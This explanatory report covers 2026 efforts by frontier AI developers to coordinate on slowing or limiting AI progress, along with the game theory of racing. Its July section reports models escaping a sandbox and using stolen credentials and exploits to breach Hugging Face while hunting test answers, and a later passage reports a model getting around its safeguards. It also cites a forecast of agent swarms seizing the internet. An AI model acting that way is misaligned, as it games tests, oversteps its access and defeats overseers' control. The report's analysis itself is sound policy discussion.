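# Can AI developers agree on where the technology is going, and what must their critics propose?

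## What it would mean for AI developers to coordinate

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Few companies qualify, and the most prominent are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and they seldom agree in public. In the second half of 2026, several of their leaders began to say that all the companies should slow down, and some added that there should be a limit on how capable AI becomes relative to humans.

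Coordination means competing developers acting on a shared understanding, which could take the form of a joint statement that binds nobody or an agreement with penalties. The case for it rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Building a model takes a lot of skilled labour because people have to think of a better design, write the training code, run experiments and work out what went wrong. A model that can do part of this work shortens the time needed to build its successor, and if the successor is better at the work, the model after that takes even less time.

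According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting feedback from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. Recursive self-improvement is roughly this loop applied to AI research.

It is harder to say how far AI has come in automating its own development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported Anthropic's claim in June that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Writing code is only part of research, so the claim covers only part of the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically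 faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This is the judgement of an insider with unusual access and a commercial stake.

Fewer people would worry about the speed of AI development if developers could rely on their models to behave as intended. A model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour diverge from its developers' intentions, sometimes in ways that appear only once it has more autonomy. If a misaligned model does much of the work on its successor, people have less time and fewer chances to catch the fault.

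### Pace and direction

A call to "slow down" can be about pace (how fast AI capabilities should grow) or direction (what kind of AI companies should build, and where development should stop or change course).

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei wrote in September that it does not mean halting model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the same view, saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A pause, by contrast, stops a defined activity, such as training a new model, for a time or until some condition is met.

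Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised the question of direction on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and they proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pacing does not address that worry, because an industry that slows down still builds the same system, only later. Companies could also accept such a limit and still race each other to reach it. Agreement between developers about pace is therefore weak evidence that they agree about direction.

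The ceiling in OpenAI's own proposal would work much like a speed limit, because it would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should eventually exceed human intelligence.

Press coverage blurs the distinction much more. VandeHei and Allen's (2026) Axios column on the November statements, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, had the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" But one of those statements, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI's leaders called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Amodei does want the government to have the power to block particular training runs or releases, but that is much less than stopping the whole field.

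### July 2026: a breach and a statement

The events that brought these ideas into ordinary politics began with a security failure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. They were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research system. According to Nolan's account of the disclosure, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said at the time that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

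Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei wrote in his September essay that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He guessed that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presented this forecast as a worry, and it explains why a contained break-in swayed people who had resisted talk of a slowdown.

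On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They add that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

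The statement's site gives the number of signatories as 1,171, while Nolan, writing the day after publication, counted more than 1,200. Their seniority matters more than their number. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. These people decide what their companies train next. Still, the statement comes from employees, not their employers, and it commits none of them to anything.

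The statement also does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing later, with support from a third party. Nolan found the language careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped to gather names from rival companies, but outsiders can learn little from a signature about what the signatory would accept.

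According to the text, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The word "frontier-wide" matters because any company can train its own models more slowly whenever it likes. The companies lack a way to slow down together, with each able to tell whether the others have done so and some authority holding them all to the same rules.

Candidates for such tools have appeared since. Anthropic has begun to work with some embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access to a developer's staff and systems, close to that of an employee. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a step towards a shared metric. Neither practice is yet common among frontier developers, so the July claim still stood in early December.

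John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the first name on the site's list, gave a more modest reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people at each company now know their counterparts elsewhere share the concern, and know that their counterparts know the same about them. A researcher who favours a slowdown but believes every rival would refuse has little reason to speak up. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

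### September to December 2026

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) timed the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Within about an hour Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

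Amodei's plan had three parts. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to do this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

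The agreement was less sudden than it looked. The three companies had been discussing a common standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which relied on unnamed sources. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

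On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page voluntary document covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is not legally enforceable, and other executives in the room, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the accord deals with control and hardly addresses the pace of development.

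Pachocki returned to the subject on 22 November in an essay calling for shared measures of AI progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Eight days later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the companies' leaders made public statements within hours of each other. Amodei published an outline for legislation and announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Altman and Brockman published their essay on limits. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

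VandeHei and Allen observed on 2 December that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. The next day, members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these as 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. As of 3 December, this timetable for setting up oversight of themselves was the firmest commitment the frontier developers shared.

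### Forms of coordination, from weakest to strongest

The forms below differ mainly in what a company gives up by taking part.

**Joint statements** require almost nothing of their signatories, and *Pacing the Frontier* is the clearest example. They can change what people believe about their rivals, but they contain no commitment that anyone could meaningfully break.

**Sharing safety information** requires developers to give up some secrecy. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with its two main competitors on safety for several weeks. The exchange seems to have been limited, since at the end of November Altman and Brockman were still complaining that they made consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs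 worked to comparable standards.

**Common standards** require money and staff time. The White House accord is one example, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop industry standards. But standards govern how a company works, and a company can meet them while training new models as fast as before.

**A common limit on progress** would slow companies that compete on speed. No such limit existed by 3 December. The nearest instance is Anthropic's rule for itself that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait, and the difference may reflect how much delay a company thinks it can accept while its rivals are free to carry on.

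**Agreement on an end point** would require companies to give up the most, because each would permanently forgo any systems beyond that point. So far, it has only been suggested. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called OpenAI's limit "a high-level idea" in the post accompanying his essay and said the details will matter a lot. The principle Hassabis endorsed is even broader, so it would be easy to sign, but two signatories could interpret it in opposite ways.

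Huamani and Chan report that Amodei has ranked possible agreements between governments in a similar order. The most feasible would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a substantial limit on the overall rate of development. He argued that the speed limit is more worthwhile than it looks, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety, but a rival government might not agree.

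### Feasibility and criticism

The record from July to December suggests that frontier developers can achieve the easier forms of coordination within weeks when events press them, but they have not yet achieved any form that would slow a competitor. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown is possible "in theory" but that the coordination it needs between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Whether she is right depends on the incentives to break an agreement, whether anyone can define a limit and check it, what competition law permits, and who stays outside the agreement. Those outside include rivals abroad and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

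The companies' critics want incompatible things. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments while small ones cannot. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a handful of labs in one country would write the rules for everyone. According to VandeHei and Allen, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models entirely.

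These objections also differ in how useful they would be to a legislator. A workable policy specifies who must do what, when, how it is measured, who checks, and what happens after a breach. Amodei's waiting period specifies at least the first few of these. *Pacing the Frontier* deliberately specifies almost none, but the statement came first and may have made the later proposals easier to voice. The two questions to settle are whether frontier developers can feasibly agree on pace or direction, and what critics must offer, beyond being right, to change what these companies do.

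## Where developers say AI should go, and how far they agree

Agreeing on a direction would remove some of the guesswork from AI developers' planning. A developer decides how quickly to hand its research over to AI partly by guessing what its rivals are about to build. If it expects one of them to have a self-improving system within a year, a careful three-year plan looks likely to leave it behind. The rival is guessing too, so both may end up preparing for a system that neither would have chosen to build.

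Agreement would also let companies prepare for events they can foresee, such as a model escaping from a test or one company pulling far ahead of the rest. Companies can settle on a response more easily before they know which of them it will hurt, because a company already in the lead has a reason to reject a rule that requires the leader to wait.

A shared end point would also make departures from it visible. Suppose every frontier developer had publicly ruled out AI that redesigns itself without human approval. A company that trained such a system would have broken its word, and its own employees could say so. Without the commitment, the same project would look like another upgrade. But the commitment has to be specific. A promise not to build AI that takes control away from humans would reveal few violations, because almost no developer would admit to building it.

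### What each developer wants to build

Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November for OpenAI deals most directly with where development should stop. They want companies to keep competing for customers and for national advantage while working together on standards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The standards would set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would also require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which agreed duties or limits begin to apply.

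Under OpenAI's proposal, a model could exceed the limit even if its developer had shown that it was safe and obedient, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough. How much the limit would restrict OpenAI depends on what counts as human ability. If human ability includes what a person can do with an AI assistant, then better AI would raise the limit.

Altman and Brockman want the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the shared measure of progress. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

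OpenAI has left the final limit to society before. In a 2023 note, Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Three years later, Altman and Brockman still offered no mechanism. The 2023 note also raised the idea of a collective agreement to limit how fast AI capability grows, whereas the November proposal restricts how far companies go.

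OpenAI has been more definite about what it will build first. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its researchers. They reject a future in which AI automates everything, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. They also want an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed.

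The blogger thezvi, in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, read this as an explicit plan for recursive self-improvement and complained that its contradictions went unaddressed. Altman and Pachocki say they want the automated researcher because alignment is itself a hard research problem, and people will not make enough progress on it without AI's help.

Amodei is more wary of recursive self-improvement. In September, he wrote that the industry should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In November, he proposed five principles for legislation: speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. None of them would cap AI's abilities. He rejects halting development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are so large (he thinks AI could cure most major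 diseases in 5 to 10 years), and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The two companies disagree about what dangers would remain if alignment worked. Amodei mostly wants time for safety work to catch up, while Altman and Brockman think there would be something to fear even after it had. OpenAI is bolder about automating research, though the gap may be narrower than it sounds. Altman and Pachocki want their automated researcher to remain steerable and connected to people, and Amodei's speed limits are aimed at *full* recursive self-improvement. To agree, the companies would have to settle how much human involvement makes self-improvement less than full.

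Hassabis has long said he wants AGI as a tool for scientific discovery, but his proposals this year have been about institutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that in July he called for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight.

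Other heads of large developers set out their aims before the Hugging Face breach, and some may have changed their minds since. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) for very capable systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, within set limits. He rejected an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed in a letter the same year, *Personal Superintelligence*, to give everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, that superintelligence should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work. He also reported that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves slowly, and took this as a sign that superintelligence was in sight.

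When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that an AI with this goal would be safe because it would find a universe with humans in it more interesting than one without them. He has also warned against training AI to lie, and after meeting US senators that September he called for a regulator to act as a referee. The end point he describes specifies an AI's goal but sets no limit on its capabilities.

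Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, went furthest. In a speech at Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, he said AGI was only the beginning and that his ultimate aim was a superintelligence that can improve itself and continually surpass humans. This is close to what Amodei wants legislators to prevent.

| Developer | Would build | Would refuse to build | Asks of government |
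|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Highly capable AI for medicine, science and growth, at a slower pace | Systems that come out of full recursive self-improvement; anything it came to think nobody could build safely | A law with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits; coordination with China on safety |
| OpenAI (Altman, Brockman, Pachocki) | An automated AI researcher; a personal AGI for everyone | Superintelligence that takes control of the future away from people | Mandatory federal safeguards; an international body that can help slow development |
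| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | AGI as a tool for science | AI that humans do not control | A US-led standards body; a global pact on human control |
| Microsoft (Suleyman) | Superintelligence for particular problems, within limits | Unbounded, highly autonomous systems | No specific law in his essay |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | A personal superintelligence for everyone | Superintelligence run centrally to automate all work | No request in his letter |
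| SpaceXAI (Musk) | AI that tries to understand the universe | AI trained to lie | A regulator to act as referee |
| Alibaba (Wu) | Self-improving superintelligence that surpasses humans | Nothing specified in his speech | No request in his speech |

Most of these people would say that humans should stay in control, but they mean different things by it. Amodei worries that nobody will control the AI, while Zuckerberg worries more that a few people will. OpenAI has raised both concerns. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. By early November he was saying that people should not cede control to superintelligence itself and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).

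An agreement that let only a few approved companies keep developing AI under close supervision would reassure people who fear losing control of AI, but it would alarm those who fear concentrated power, because the agreement itself would concentrate power.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more demanding promise in its April 2018 charter than any in its November post. It said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is the kind of advance preparation recommended in the case for shared direction. OpenAI made the promise years before ChatGPT, when it had far less to lose by keeping it.

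OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave one example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would estimate those odds, or who would decide whether a rival had the right values. Assisting could mean lending researchers, handing over computing power or standing aside. OpenAI also did not say what it would do if two rivals got close at the same time, or if the leading project did not want help.

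The promise also applies only if someone else gets close to AGI first. On 3 September, Brockman ended the launch briefing for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" and added that he personally thought AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). If he is right and OpenAI got there first, the promise never applied and no longer can.

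Much depends on the definition of AGI, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how unstable that definition can be when money is involved. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived, under a clause whose changes Willison (2026) traced in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's revenue-share payments independent of its technological progress, and Willison took this to be the end of the clause. Rivals trying to agree on where to stop would probably find it harder to settle on a definition than these partners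 did, since the partners had good reason to want a clear contract.

The promise to assist is still formally in place. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and Willison found its text unchanged since at least March 2019. Although the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional company in 2025, the commitment "remains binding", according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan. But a court would have little to enforce, because the promise leaves its terms to later agreements.

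OpenAI's more recent statements point away from the promise to step aside. Altman's five principles of April omit it, as Desmarais (2026) highlighted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In June, OpenAI (2026) cited those principles in its public policy agenda as the guide to its work. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding further. That is a much weaker commitment, because OpenAI could resume competing as soon as it judged the problem solved. Altman did not announce that the principles replace the charter, although he promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change.

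### Disagreement about how close AGI is

A promise that depends on the odds of success within two years requires people in the field to roughly agree on those odds, and they don't. Brockman thinks AGI is here. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach human-level intelligence. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different design, in which a system learns an internal model of the world and uses it to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that deep learning is unreliable on its own and needs to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning.

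The models have since done much better than many sceptics expected. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But Tech Trenches pointed out that the launch materials had no score for GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is closer than FrontierMath to the charter's definition of AGI. High scores on problems with answer keys are strong evidence that these models can reason about hard mathematics, but weaker evidence that they can do most people's jobs.

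This disagreement makes it harder to agree on a plan because the value of slowing down depends on it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models are far more capable, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who shares LeCun's view could accept this reasoning and conclude that it is still too early for a pause. If the systems that will matter have a different design and do not exist yet, studying today's models would reduce the risk much less.

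The same problem affects what the companies would measure. A developer whose system does something other than predict text could get past a limit on perplexity without its score changing. Altman and Brockman say that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, but the measure they favour suits their own. A sceptic might still agree to a ceiling on superintelligence because he does not expect to reach it for decades, but he would have no reason to change his work this year, and his rivals would learn little from his signature.

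### Agreeing on practices without agreeing on reasons

Developers may be able to cooperate without first agreeing about any of this. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people with incompatible beliefs can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one out of religious duty and the other because the species may be useful to medicine. Sunstein thought that legal systems rely on such agreements all the time, because judges and citizens who had to settle their deepest disagreements first would never decide anything.

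Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They argued that researchers worried about AI's immediate harms and those worried about its long-term dangers could work together on selected policies that served both groups, while each kept its own view of what mattered most.

The idea fits much of what frontier developers have done so far. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about automated research, but they tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing among several forms of collaboration, along with sharing incident reports, exchanging alignment methods and pooling computing power for safety work. None of these requires the companies to agree on where AI should go. Neither do embedded evaluators, which Altman agreed to within hours of Amodei's proposal.

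People who disagree about timelines can still cooperate in this way. Musk and Marcus both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although Marcus doubted that those models were anywhere near AGI and was more worried about the harm that unreliable systems could do in the meantime. The letter did not produce a pause, but its signatories' different reasons for signing were not the cause.

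Some safety practices may spread among developers without any agreement on where AI should go. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account of his strategy, and he concedes that commercial pressure in the opposite direction is very real.

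A shared purpose becomes harder to do without when someone has to interpret a rule. Altman and Brockman accept that applying shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and that judgment depends on what people think the rule is for. Suppose companies agree, without stating their reasons, that humans must approve each step of automated AI research, and one company then has a person approve a thousand steps a day. The companies would end up arguing about those reasons, because a developer who wanted the rule in order to slow progress would call this a breach, while one who wanted it so that someone could always press stop might be satisfied.

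The principle Hassabis endorsed in November, that humans must always control AI, has a related weakness in that it is abstract, so people can agree on it and still disagree about how to apply it. Sunstein distinguished agreement on a practice from this kind of agreement, such as when people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether abortion is murder.

Vague wording cannot reconcile people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build it with anything like present methods, and they want an international ban. They and OpenAI could both support better security or a six-week delay. But under OpenAI's principles, a company may continue past a threshold once it shows that it has met the conditions for doing so. Someone who wants superintelligence never to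 exist would still object, and might also refuse to help design the conditions, since meeting them gives a company permission to continue work that this person wants to stop.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, got around this by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. People could sign whether they hoped those conditions would be met or were sure they never would be, but they would stop agreeing once a company claimed to have met them.

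## Why companies that prefer a slower pace may still race

Even if every frontier developer wanted a slower pace, each would have to choose its own speed without being sure what the others would do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why companies that want the same outcome fail to reach it.

Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, safety work has time to catch up. If both race, neither gains on the other and both are in more danger. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rival. The invented numbers below show how much a company might value each outcome in two games.

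| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing gets it 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, 2 instead of 0. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed down. A stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In this game, each company does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to slow down or to race.

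The games differ in only one number, which determines whether assurance is enough. In the stag hunt, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A credible promise from the rival might make it that confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by racing even if it were certain its rival would slow down, so promises achieve nothing unless the payoffs change. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a penalty above 2 would make slowing down the best choice whatever the rival did.

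Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* bases its label on the idea that everyone may be safer if the labs slow down together, while any lab that slows alone risks defeat, but this is true in both games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models handle such conflicts, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

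The companies' leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. The exchange is fairly weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down and so has reason to sound willing.

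### Early models and the conditions for cooperation

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled an AI race well before the current companies were competing. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each is tempted to skimp on safety precautions to finish first. In this model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

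More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* found that the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other. This makes sense if a leading team takes more risks when it knows a competitor is close behind. Each team in the model can use what it knows about its rivals to decide how careful to be, but it decides only once, so it cannot respond if a rival later speeds up.

Six years later, three researchers at OpenAI asked what would make developers more likely to cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions:

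- each company is more confident that the others will cooperate;
- the companies gain more when they all cooperate;
- a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't;
- a company gains less by taking advantage of the others' cooperation;
- the companies lose more if nobody cooperates.

These conditions change the payoffs in a table like the one above. If slowing down alone were worth 1 in the stag hunt instead of 0, a company would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would slow down too, instead of 67%. Trust also tends to produce more trust, because a company that visibly trusts its rival becomes easier to trust in return. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

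They also considered why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't all cut safety to the minimum. The explanation they found most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause. AI companies pay for less of the harm from their own failures, so competition can push their safety standards lower.

Companies that expect to face the same choice many times also have a reason to cooperate now, because a rival they betray can retaliate later. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble a stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues warned that if AI progress were very fast, the race might be more like a game that companies play only once, with little time to retaliate.

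### When racing stops being the best choice

The game can also change as the technology advances. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. Progress increases profits but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

While the risk is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, each prefers to stop if its rival stops, but not otherwise. Two companies with nothing to gain from an agreement today could therefore face a stag hunt later, simply because the technology has become more dangerous.

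If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, fear of disaster eventually stops them both, but it may do so very late. A firm keeps going while the proportional increase in its profits is greater than the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already. If another year of development would raise profits by 20%, the firms might continue until the hazard reached 20% a year. Because they count only their own lost profits, they could take a gamble that is reasonable for them but terrible for everyone else.

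The result is worse if firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped. The rival of the firm that stops first pulls ahead and keeps adding to the risk. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, in which case disaster is certain to come eventually.

Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival is reckless and would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh studied a case in which the risk is already high enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When it is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

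### How two companies could pace themselves

Real companies can slow down, wait and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in a second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), published twelve days after Amodei's September essay. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its progress so far, so it keeps what it has built when it pauses. A safety level rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than a racing firm's capability grows. The safety level could represent the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are.

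There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the safety level. If the more capable firm goes above it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. This risk may grow the further that firm gets above the safety level. Pausing does not remove the risk until safety catches up, because the dangerous system already exists.

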